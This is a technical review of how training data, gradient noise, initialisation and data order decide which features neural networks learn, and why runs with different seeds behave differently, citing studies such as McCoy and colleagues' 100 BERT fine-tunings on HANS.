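These terms have different consequences for a comparison of seeds. The contributions of the sample and its target noise do not depend on the initial matrix. Runs on the same examples with the same noisy targets would therefore all depart from the symmetry in the same direction. Changing only the initial weights could make a preference look systematic when it was an accident of the dataset. (In practice, diffusion training usually draws fresh noise throughout, so part of the target noise does vary with the seed.)

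The linear model cannot be used to determine how large each effect is in deep networks. Its equations contain no self-amplifying growth, so a small initial difference fades, whereas in a three-layer network it might lead to a different solution.

### How much data a complex feature needs

More data does more than reduce sampling noise. It can also make a complex feature worth learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset, one can first describe a rule for predicting them and then use extra bits to correct the rule's uncertainty. The total cost is

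*C* + *Nh*,

where *C* is the length of the rule's description in bits, *N* is the number of examples and *h* is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves to be sent.

A simple rule has a small *C* but may have a large *h*. The complex rule becomes cheaper overall once

*N* > (*C*_complex − *C*_simple) / (*h*_simple − *h*_complex).

Suppose the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the simple rule and saves 0.05 bits per label. The savings equal the extra description length at 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the complex rule saves only 500 bits on the labels, so its total is still 500 bits longer. With 40,000 examples, it saves 2,000 bits on the labels, which makes its total 1,000 bits shorter.

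The formula measures both strength and availability in bits. A feature that predicts 85% of the labels leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that predicts 90% leaves 0.47. If the better feature requires 1,000 extra bits, it takes over at about 7,100 examples, and if it requires 10,000, at about 71,000.

Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of a feature from how much data a network needs to learn it. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the extra bits needed to encode new labels before the networks' predictions stopped improving. A feature that a network learns from few examples has a short description by this measure.

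Their test was a variant of Colored MNIST, a task with red and green digits. In one setting, colour predicted 75% of the labels and shape predicted all of them. Small networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. In another setting, shape predicted 85% of the labels, while colour and a pattern in the last column of pixels together predicted all of them. The pattern showed which of two colour codes applied to the image, and the network had to memorize 100 patterns to use the codes. It relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to colour and pattern when it had more.

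The second result means that extra data can make a network less robust, because the patterns would be useless on images from a new source, while shape would still predict the label. At dataset sizes between the two crossovers, the network relies more on the feature a person would want it to use.

Across many such settings, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976. As predicted, the networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less predictive, and switched to the patterns later when there were more of them. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because measuring description length requires training many networks from scratch.

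The theory also depends on the networks more than the word "compression" suggests, because it uses the learning curve for each feature by itself to predict what happens when the features occur together. It does not derive those curves from the data.

The compression formula implies an abrupt switch, but the measured reliance changed gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that networks near the crossover use both features, in which case all runs there would be similar mixtures. Another possibility is that individual networks switch abruptly at different dataset sizes, and the curves look gradual because they average three to ten runs per size, each with a different sample of examples. In that case, the choice of feature near the crossover would vary from run to run.

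### The free-energy version

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, leads to a similar crossover from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, in proportion to how plausible they were beforehand and how well they fit the data. The probability of a whole region of weights is proportional to e^(−*F*), where *F* is the region's free energy. For large *N*,

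*F* ≈ *Ne* + λ ln *N*,

where *e* is the lowest loss per example in the region, in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 units). The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the definition of "nearly" becomes stricter. It is half the number of parameters in a standard statistical model, but can be much smaller in a neural network. A region with a small λ contains many settings that fit almost equally well.

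A complex feature with a lower loss replaces the simple one when *N*(*e*_simple − *e*_complex) exceeds (λ_complex − λ_simple) ln *N*. This penalty for complexity grows slowly with the amount of data, whereas the description length in the compression formula is fixed. With a difference of 70 in λ and a gain of 0.05 bits per label, the crossover is again at about 20,000 examples. If the gain is halved, the crossover moves to 40,000 examples under the compression formula and about 43,000 under the free-energy formula.

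The accounts are more similar than they appear. The Bayesian theory predicts that the extra loss on the next label after *i* examples is λ/*i*, which adds up to about λ ln *N* over *N* examples. The description length that Marty and colleagues measured would also grow logarithmically if their networks kept improving slowly without levelling off.

For a true Bayesian learner, chance would matter only very close to the crossover. In the example, if we ignore smaller terms in *F*, the odds between the features are less than 20 to 1 only within about 100 examples of the crossover. At 22,000 examples, they favour the complex feature by more than 10²⁶ to 1.

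Stochastic gradient descent does not necessarily behave this way, because it follows one path from one starting point. Free energy and parameter volume do not depend on the initial weights or the optimizer, but the features a network learns can depend on both. In the three-layer model, swapping the initial weights of two equally strong features changes which one wins, although both solutions have the same free energy.

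Limited training time can also make a network behave differently from an ideal compressor. Paren trained a transformer on a parity that depends on nine of 18 input bits. About 16 bits are enough to describe this rule, so an ideal compressor would need only a few dozen examples. After 10,000 training steps, the transformer's test accuracy was 76% with 8,000 examples but 50%, no better than guessing, with 80,000. It could not fit the larger training set in that time. With ten times as many steps, it learned the rule perfectly from the same 80,000 examples. Enough data to favour a complex feature in theory therefore helps only if the network trains long enough to learn it.

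A network can also miss a better solution that it is able to represent. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a new network with the same architecture learns both features of each class if it trains to match both the labels and the averaged outputs of several networks. In their experiments with the 34-layer design, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.7% to 73.7%. Ordinary training does not learn the second feature, although a compressor would choose it if learning it took fewer bits than memorizing the exceptions.

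### What widens or narrows the near-tie zone

In the table, "proved" refers to the simplified model named in each row.

| Change | Effect on the near-tie zone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Larger strength gap | Moves the features out of the zone, unless a head start or higher availability favours the weaker one | Proved in the two-feature model |
| Larger availability gap | Moves equally strong features out of the zone, but can bring unequal ones into it by offsetting the strength gap | Measured for average reliance; conjectured for variation between seeds |
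| Smaller initial weights | Narrow the zone with two layers; leave the winner unchanged with three or more | Proved in the two-feature model for small weights |
| Greater depth | Widens the zone, because a smaller head start cancels the same strength gap | Proved in the two-feature model; conjectured for ordinary networks |
| Greater width | Reduces variation between runs where many units contribute together | Measured by Vyas and colleagues |
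| Greater width, with self-amplifying units | Need not remove the zone | Proved by Allen-Zhu and Li for widths up to the number of classes |
| More data | Moves features away from a tie once *N* is well past their crossover, but can create a tie on the way there | Measured for average reliance by Marty and colleagues; conjectured for variation between seeds |

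## How gradient noise and data order select among equally good solutions

A network with more weights than it needs can fit the same training data in many ways. The weight settings that fit equally well often form a connected curve or surface, known as a set of degenerate minima. The loss is the same everywhere on this set, so where training ends can depend on the initial weights and on noise in the gradient. Some of this noise comes from the random choice of minibatches. Researchers sometimes add label noise by changing the labels slightly at random at every step.

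### One noisy step on the curve *uv* = 1

A small network multiplies its input by a weight *u* and then by a weight *v*. If the input and the correct output are both 1, its loss is ½(*uv* − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve *uv* = 1. The points on this curve differ in flatness, which is how slowly the loss rises when the weights move. A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. On the curve, the trace equals *u*² + *v*². It is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and reaches its minimum of 2 at (1, 1), the flattest point by this measure.

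Let *h* be the learning rate and *g* the residual, the output minus the label. One step of gradient descent changes *u* to *u* − *hgv* and *v* to *v* − *hgu*. When we square both new weights and subtract, the terms with a single *h* cancel. The step therefore multiplies the imbalance *u*² − *v*² by exactly

1 − *h*²*g*².

With exact labels, *g* soon falls to zero and the imbalance stops changing. If training starts at *u* = 2 and *v* = 0.1 with *h* = 0.01, the imbalance falls by less than 0.1% before the network fits the label. The initial weights therefore determine where on the curve training ends.

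Label noise keeps *g* away from zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, each step shrinks the imbalance by 0.0025% on average, so it halves about every 28,000 steps, whereas fitting the label takes only a few hundred. A network that starts at (2, 0.5) is near (1.52, 0.66) after 28,000 steps and near (1.03, 0.97) after 140,000.

The drift occurs because the random steps in *u* are proportional to *v*, and vice versa, so the smaller weight takes the larger steps. These steps increase both weights' squares on average, but they increase the smaller weight's square more. The gradient that brings the product back to 1 lowers both squares by the same amount, so the gap between them closes.

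*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) simulates almost the same problem, starting from weights of 1 and 6, an imbalance of −35. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 left the imbalance near −35. A rate of 0.04 was too large for the weights to settle at such a steep minimum, and the imbalance moved to about −3. When the label cycled through 0, 1 and 2, the imbalance reached about zero at both rates.

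### Slow drift in larger networks

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a local version of this result for smooth networks of any width and depth trained with squared error and label noise. They measure how sensitive the network's output is to its weights by averaging the squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. For perfect solutions, this average is proportional to the trace of the Hessian of the loss. Training drifts away from a perfect solution if small movements along the set of perfect solutions could lower the average, and otherwise stays nearby for a long time.

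The proof covers only a short stretch of the drift. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to long movements and larger learning rates. They showed that training with label noise approaches a point where the gradient of the loss plus a penalty is nearly zero. For small steps, the penalty is

(*h*σ²/*B*) × ¼ × the trace of the Hessian,

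where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise and *B* is the batch size. In the *uv* model, this penalty shrinks the imbalance at the rate *h*²σ² per step, which agrees with the direct calculation. With large steps, the penalty weighs the steepest directions more heavily. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds the flattest solution, only a point from which the penalized loss has no clear downhill direction.

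Li, Wang and Arora (2022), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the same drift over a number of steps proportional to 1/*h*². Halving the learning rate *h* therefore quadruples the number of steps the drift takes, but only doubles the number needed for the initial fit.

Blanc and colleagues illustrated the effect by fitting curves to 12 points with two-layer ReLU networks. Without label noise, networks from five random starts all passed through the points but followed different, irregular curves between them. With label noise, networks from ten random starts all settled on similar, simple curves, with straight lines through points that lay on a line. They explain this by showing that if a network's curve has unnecessary bends, its output can always be made less sensitive to its weights.

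Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise can also move a deep network away from a bad solution. They first trained an 18-layer image network on random labels and then on the correct ones, which gave 100% accuracy on the training images but only 48% on test images. They then continued training while flipping each label with probability 0.2 at every step. Test accuracy rose to within one percentage point of an ordinary network's, while the trace of the Hessian fell. This correlation comes from a few runs and doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement.

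Ordinary minibatch noise does not move a network that fits every example exactly, because every minibatch then has a gradient of zero. Blanc and colleagues suggest that minibatches could act like label noise when the data are hard to fit. Label noise is equivalent to including two copies of each example with slightly different labels, which no network can fit at once. But minibatch noise doesn't always behave like label noise. Damian and colleagues constructed a case in which it makes the weights circle forever among equally good solutions, so it isn't lowering any fixed penalty.

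### Why noise can produce sparse solutions

In a two-layer diagonal network, each input is multiplied by its own pair of weights, and the output is the sum of the results. Each pair behaves like the *uv* model, so label noise balances its two weights. The trace is then proportional to a sum over inputs, where each term is the absolute value of the pair's product times the input's mean square. Penalizing these absolute values tends to set many of the products to zero, so the network uses few inputs.

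HaoChen and colleagues proved a similar result for a closely related model. As Damian and colleagues summarize it, training with label noise recovers the correct rule when that rule uses few inputs, even though the network has enough weights to fit the data in many other ways.

Minibatch noise can have a similar effect before the network fits its data. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, found that this noise leads to the solution that noise-free training would reach from smaller initial weights. In these networks, smaller initial weights give sparser solutions.

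### Noise and two redundant features

The same calculation shows which of two redundant features label noise favours. In the two-layer version of the two-feature model, each feature passes through two equal weights *a*ᵢ and contributes *c*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ*a*ᵢ² to the output. At a perfect fit, *c*₁ + *c*₂ = 1. The output's derivative with respect to each weight for feature *i* is *s*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, so the trace is

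2(*s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂).

If the strengths are equal, the trace is the same for every split, so noise does not favour either feature. If they differ, the trace is lowest when the weaker feature contributes everything. That feature needs larger weights for the same contribution, but the output is less sensitive to changes in them.

This is the reverse of the order of learning, in which the stronger feature grows first. Both effects appear in the logarithm of *a*ᵢ², which changes during training by approximately

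2*s*ᵢ*T* − *s*ᵢ²*N*.

*T* is the sum of −*hg* over all steps, which is the same accumulated error as in the noise-free model, and *N* is the sum of *h*²*g*². The *T* term helps the stronger feature fit the data quickly. The *N* term is negligible at first, but with label noise it keeps growing past the point where *T* would level off without the noise.

Suppose *s*₁ = 1, *s*₂ = 0.5 and all the weights start at 0.01. Feature 1 supplies 99.5% of the output when the network first fits the label. With *h* = 0.01 and label noise of 0.5, the two features contribute equally after about 790,000 steps, and feature 2 supplies 99% of the output after about 1.2 million. If training stopped once the loss was low, we would see only the preference for feature 1.

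Weight decay opposes the effect of label noise by favoring the feature with the larger signal, which needs smaller weights. If the penalty is (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, weight decay has the stronger effect when λ exceeds *h*σ²*s*₁*s*₂/2, which is about 0.0006 in this example.

The preference for the smaller signal does not hold even in a three-layer version of the model, where the trace is proportional to *s*₁^(2/3)*c*₁^(4/3) + *s*₂^(2/3)*c*₂^(4/3) and is lowest when both features contribute. For equal strengths, an even split has a trace about 21% lower than a solution that uses one feature. Label noise can therefore slowly undo a winner-take-all outcome. In the earlier example, where a 10% lead produced a split of 0.999 to 0.001, the same noise would bring the split to 0.75 to 0.25 after roughly half a million steps. Which features noise favours in an ordinary deep network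 is therefore an open question.

### Collapse onto smaller networks

Noise can also remove units from a network. Two identical hidden units stay identical under gradient descent, and a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero often stays at zero. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one. Chen, Kunin and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) that noise can draw the weights towards such a state even when the average gradient pushes them away.

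The one-weight network behind the minimal equation for symmetry breaking, with output *x*² and label *m*, shows how. If the label also contains random noise ξ, each training step multiplies *x* by

1 + *h*(*m* + ξ − *x*²).

When *x* is near zero, each step multiplies it by a random factor whose average is 1 + *hm*, which is greater than 1. But random variation in the factor tends to shrink *x* over many steps, because a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original value. On average, the logarithm of |*x*| changes by about *hm* − *h*²σ²/2 per step, so *x* typically shrinks to zero if *h*σ² is greater than 2*m*.

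For *m* = 0.01 and label noise of 0.5, the weight grows if *h* = 0.01. If *h* = 0.1, it typically halves about every 2,800 steps until the network outputs nothing. With a larger *m*, the weight would survive the same noise. Noise removes the weak signal here, whereas in the two-layer model it favoured the weaker of two features. The results differ because those features were redundant, so one could take over the other's contribution, while this network has nothing to replace a lost signal.

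Chen and colleagues also found vanishing and duplicate units in trained image networks. They argue that this collapse explains why a long early period with a large learning rate can improve accuracy on new data. The learning rate and the noise determine how strong a signal must be to survive, but if two units have equally strong signals, chance can still determine which one disappears.

### Which symmetries noise can break

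On the curve *uv* = 1, multiplying *u* by a number and dividing *v* by the same number leaves the output unchanged, yet label noise pushes training towards one point on the curve. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for when this happens.

Gradient descent with finite steps behaves approximately like continuous descent on the loss plus *h*/4 times the squared length of the update direction *U*, or the average squared length if updates are random. This extra term comes from the finite step size, so it exists even without noise, but then it vanishes once the gradient reaches zero. In the *uv* model with label noise, the term at a perfect fit is *h*σ²(*u*² + *v*²)/4, the same as the trace penalty.

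Now take a continuous change of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. Let *Q* be the direction in which it moves them and *J* the matrix of derivatives of *Q*. The extra term leaves this symmetry intact, to first order, only if

*U*ᵀ(*J* + *J*ᵀ)*U* = 0.

For the rescaling of *u* and *v*, the left-hand side is 2*g*²(*v*² − *u*²). This is zero only if the residual is zero or the weights are equal in size, so noise breaks the symmetry everywhere else. Rotations of the weights always meet the condition, so the extra term never favours one rotated solution over another.

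Ziyin and colleagues also prove that the term is unchanged by discrete symmetries that preserve distances, such as swapping two units or reversing the signs of weights. If two features are exactly interchangeable, the term can favour using both over using only one, as in the three-layer example, but it can't favour one feature over the other. Which of the two is chosen is therefore still random.

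They tested one consequence in a small two-layer transformer that learned to reverse sequences in which 5% of the target symbols were wrong. After initial training, they multiplied or divided the learning rate by five. The higher rate made the updates fluctuate less, whereas in a simple linear model it made them fluctuate more. They attribute the difference to the transformer having many equally good solutions, which lets it move to a less noisy one.

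### What data order decides

The drift towards flat solutions is an average effect that acts in the same direction in every run. The order of the examples, however, can give either of two equal features a small lead that then grows.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose both features in the two-feature model have an average signal of 1, and each signal varies independently between examples with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both features start with weights of 0.01, and training uses one new example per step with *h* = 0.01. The two-layer model reaches the right average output after about 450 steps. By then, the variation between examples has typically made one feature's weights about 15% larger than the other's, which splits the pathway weights about 57 to 43. With three layers, early growth is much slower and a small lead matters more, so the typical split is about 82 to 18.

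A second run with the same initial weights could favour the other feature. Averaging each step over 100 examples would reduce the typical lead by a factor of ten, and smaller steps would also reduce it. (In this example, much longer training would favour using both features, because their independent variations partly cancel.)

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured when data order stops having large effects in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for some time, made two copies, and finished training each copy on a different order of the data. They then averaged the copies' weights in varying proportions and measured the error of the resulting networks. If the error stayed low at every proportion, they called the original network stable at the moment of copying.

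A small network for handwritten digits was stable from the start. A 20-layer image network became stable about 3% of the way through training on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network about 20% of the way through training on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Data order after that point still changed the final weights, but the copies remained in the same connected low-error region. Networks in the same region can still produce different outputs for unusual inputs.

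Before a network becomes stable, a tiny disturbance can have lasting effects. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) compared training runs that were identical except for a small change to the weights at a chosen time. Changes early in training reliably led to different minima with higher loss between them, but this sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. The results are consistent with early leads growing, but they don't show that the diverging networks used different features.

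### How fast networks forget their initial weights

Das and colleagues studied how long the initial weights matter by changing their overall size. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 sizes of initial weights and ten seeds per size. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every size, but test accuracy was 85.0% for the smallest initial weights and 58.6% for the largest.

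Das and colleagues hardly reduced this gap by extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs. Changing the optimizer reduced it much more, from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3 with Adam and 4.0 with Muon. With plain SGD, the result also stopped depending on the initial size when they raised the learning rate to 0.01 and added enough weight decay. With a standard recipe of a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images, test accuracy was 94.2% at both the smallest and the largest initial size.

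Das and colleagues explain these differences by how quickly each part of training can change the imbalance between layers. After *K* steps with batch size *B* and weight decay λ, they estimate the accumulated effect as follows:

| Source of forgetting | Accumulated effect |
|---|---|
| Minibatch noise | *Kh*²/*B* |
| Weight decay | *Kh*λ |
| Adaptive optimizers such as Adam | *Kh* |

For the slow SGD runs with batches of 128, the first quantity was only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which is consistent with the lasting gap. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, the second quantity was about 0.94 and a gap of 17.4 points remained. With five times as much weight decay, the second quantity was about 4.7 and the gap fell to less than one point. These estimates come from linear networks, and Das and colleagues use them to organize their results, not as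 a theorem about image networks.

Adaptive optimizers don't always remove the initial imbalance between weights. In the simulation that started from weights of 1 and 6, Adam without minibatch noise moved the imbalance only from −35 to about −27, because the gradient vanished once the network fitted the label. Adam did balance the weights when the labels changed during training.

Training can also remove the effect of the initial weights' size without removing their bias towards one feature. Large initial weights can keep a network in the lazy regime, so their effect on accuracy is easy to see, but Allen-Zhu and Li showed that networks can learn different features from different seeds and still have almost the same accuracy. In the two-layer model with equally strong features, label noise and weight decay both balance the weights within each pathway. After that, each step multiplies both features'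 weights by the same factor, so any lead from the initial weights remains.

### Training without gradient noise

If gradient noise is essential for choosing good solutions, networks trained without it should do worse on new data. Damian and colleagues found that their image network reached only 76% test accuracy when every step used the whole training set. Adding label noise afterwards raised its accuracy to the level reached with ordinary SGD.

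But Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) largely closed this gap in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They also avoided minibatch noise by computing each step from the whole training set, but they adjusted the training settings and added a penalty on the length of the gradient. Their 18-layer network then matched SGD on CIFAR-10, with more than 95% test accuracy. This penalty resembles the extra term that Ziyin and colleagues derive for finite steps. The experiment therefore shows that minibatch noise can be replaced, but the preference it creates may still matter.

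Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) went further in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* and fitted networks without gradient descent. One of their methods drew random weights until a set happened to fit the training data, which directly tests the parameter-volume account of simplicity bias. On the small problems where this was feasible, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, as that account predicts. But similar test accuracy does not show that the two kinds of network rely on the same features.

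## Which differences between training runs change behaviour

Two training runs with different seeds almost never end with the same weights, but many of the differences between them have no effect on the networks' answers. There are three cases:

- Both networks compute the same function, but with their hidden units in a different order. One network may detect ears with unit 3 and the other with unit 7.
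- The networks work differently inside but give the same answer to every relevant input. The networks that learned to add modulo 59 kept different circles in different runs, yet they learned the same sums.
- The networks agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on others. The transformers that Li and colleagues trained on brackets could all classify ordinary strings, but some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

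Behaviour differs only if the networks disagree on some input. An ordinary test set may contain few inputs for which the candidate features predict different answers, so researchers usually have to construct them. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check whether two networks agree on all of them, but there are far too many possible photographs to do the same for image classifiers.

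### Reordered units

If two hidden units in the same layer exchange all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same. A layer with *n* units therefore has *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*) orderings that compute the same function, which is 3,628,800 for 10 units. Standard initialization draws the weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so every ordering is equally likely and the random seed determines which one a run produces.

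This permutation symmetry makes it misleading to compare two networks weight by weight. Suppose a network computes the absolute value |*x*| with two ReLU units, whose incoming weights are 1 and −1 and whose outgoing weights are both 1. A second run may end with incoming weights of −1 and 1. If we average the two networks' weights, both incoming weights become 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If we first swap the second network's units, the averaged network computes |*x*|.

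Researchers test whether two solutions lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, by measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights, as Frankle and colleagues did with copies of one network. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) calls two networks linearly connected if the error stays nearly constant along the line. Networks trained from separate random starts often fail this test.

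In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the units explains most of these failures, and that most solutions found by SGD would lie in a single basin once their units were matched. *Model Merging* (2026) describes two ways to find the matching order. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same data. Weight matching needs no data and uses the order that gives the largest overlap between the two networks' weights, which is the sum of the products of corresponding weights. In the |*x*| example, the overlap of the incoming weights is −2 before the swap and 2 after it.

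Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa developed three matching algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). The algorithms joined large image networks within minutes and with no barrier. They failed on thin networks, which have few units per layer, so the researchers concluded that permutation symmetry is only part of the explanation.

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in linear networks with invertible weight matrices, a path of perfect solutions joins any two perfect solutions after a suitable reordering of units. The path need not be straight. Without reordering, some solutions lie on separate pieces of the solution set, like the two branches of the curve *uv* = 1. Exchanging two units can move a network from one piece to another.

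Matching more than two networks is harder. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence covers only pairs. Network A may need its neurons in one order to match network B and in a different order to match network C. However, barriers among three networks shrank as the networks got wider.

### When units keep their places

If an architecture treats its units differently, the same unit may learn the same feature in every run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call this neuron identifiability. They studied networks in which each unit has some random weights that stay fixed during training and are the same in every run. If a unit's fixed weights already point towards a feature, the unit needs only small trained weights to compute it. Training tends to favour small weights, so that unit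 is likely to learn the feature in every run.

Removing the symmetry from the weights is not enough to make the average of two networks perform well. In some of the networks, each unit lacked a different random set of connections, so no two units were formally interchangeable. The average of two such networks still performed badly, and reordering the units helped about as much as it did in ordinary networks. Bürgin and colleagues attribute this to correlations in real data. A unit with no connection to one pixel can get nearly the same information from other pixels, so on real images most units can still compute most features.

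Large fixed weights worked better, because moving a feature to another unit required much larger trained weights. The effect depended on how many directions the data varied in. For networks with 64 hidden units and artificial data that varied in 32 directions, averaging two runs without reordering lowered training accuracy by 6.1 percentage points. When the data varied in only two directions, accuracy fell by 46.4 points, because the 64 sets of fixed weights had little room to differ. Both figures come from only two pairs of networks. Large fixed weights also restrict which features a network can learn.

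Reordering a network's hidden units never changes its answers, so it cannot explain why two runs behave differently. A barrier that remains between two runs after matching could be a sign of different behaviour, but only if the matching algorithm found the right order.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known example of training runs that behave alike on ordinary data but differently on other data comes from language processing. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

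They then tested every run on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This gives the wrong answer for "The cook thanked the waiter" and "The waiter thanked the cook". The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
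|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut correct | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| HANS, added prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When the subject and object were swapped, some runs followed the shortcut every time and others resisted it in most cases. On passive sentences, all 100 runs failed almost completely, treating "The waiter was thanked by the cook" as implying "The waiter thanked the cook". The training data and inductive bias apparently determined this result, so changing the seed made almost no difference.

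McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine where a run ends. They expect even more variation if researchers also repeat BERT's original training, which all 100 runs shared.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) showed that the problem extends beyond language. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed. They then applied stress tests, each of which checks one property that matters in practice, and found underspecification in all four areas.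 The evidence is the variation in stress-test results between runs. A low average is not enough, because a test that every run fails in the same way, like the passive sentences, points to a different problem.

Underspecification also affects claims that one method is better than another. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of medical image classification papers had more than a 5% chance of making such a claim falsely. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to that calculation. Its preliminary results, from simulations, show that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim that a method is better.

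### How much of the spread is noise

Equally good networks get different scores on a finite test set because chance affects which examples each one gets right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this effect by training a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

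Almost none of this was a real difference in quality. Jordan split the test set into halves and selected the quarter of runs that scored best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by 0.033 points between runs.

The reason is that the networks made nearly independent errors. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. If run after run gets example *i* wrong with probability ε*ᵢ*, independent errors on *n* examples give the test score a variance of

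(1/*n*²) Σ*ᵢ* ε*ᵢ*(1 − ε*ᵢ*).

For CIFAR-10, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured value.

The same formula gives a rough check on the BERT runs. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.9% of the 9,815 ordinary pairs, so the average of ε*ᵢ*(1 − ε*ᵢ*) is at most about 0.035. Independent errors would then produce a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. The observed range of 1.2 points over 100 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24, so much of this spread could be noise. Noise cannot explain the standard deviation of 17 points on the HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects. Independent errors could produce one that large only on a test with fewer than nine examples, and HANS has far more.

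Jordan also reports two exceptions to his result. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task, the real differences had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. He also tested 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The real differences between them had a standard deviation of 0.257 points on a set of sketches, compared with 0.034 on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

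The spread on sketches is still far smaller than the spread on HANS, probably because two features can still predict the same label on unfamiliar inputs. In a varied set of sketches, one network may do better on some pictures and another on others, while every example in a HANS category tests the same shortcut.

Jordan's main result therefore covers only the average accuracy of fully trained networks on data like their training data. Two runs can still give different answers, and Jordan cites earlier work which found that two networks disagree on about as many examples as each gets wrong. In medical imaging, for example, the answer for a particular scan may matter more than average accuracy. Networks with equal accuracy can also use different features, as Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem showed.

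### Separate basins

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined whether the 100 BERT models' differences in behaviour show up in their weights. They first compared the five best and five worst models on the word-overlap part of HANS. Along the straight line between the weights of a good model and a bad one, the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs rose, but it rose little or not at all between two good models or two bad ones.

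They then measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Using its height as the distance between the models, they found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster tended to use sentence structure, though they also used some structural shortcuts. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the flatness of its minimum did. Models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing formed similar clusters.

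Unmatched units probably do not explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues used the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to reorder the units within each attention head, but found no order better than the original. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT, which may have kept the units in the same order. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that a better order could exist.

Longer training did not usually move a model to the other cluster. On the question task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in.

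*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing models by basin and dividing them by HANS accuracy as essentially equivalent. Juneja and colleagues more cautiously describe the relation as continuous, since models nearer the boundary behave a little more like those on the other side. Loss on HANS was also lower partway between two shortcut models, so their basin contained solutions that relied less on the shortcut than either model did.

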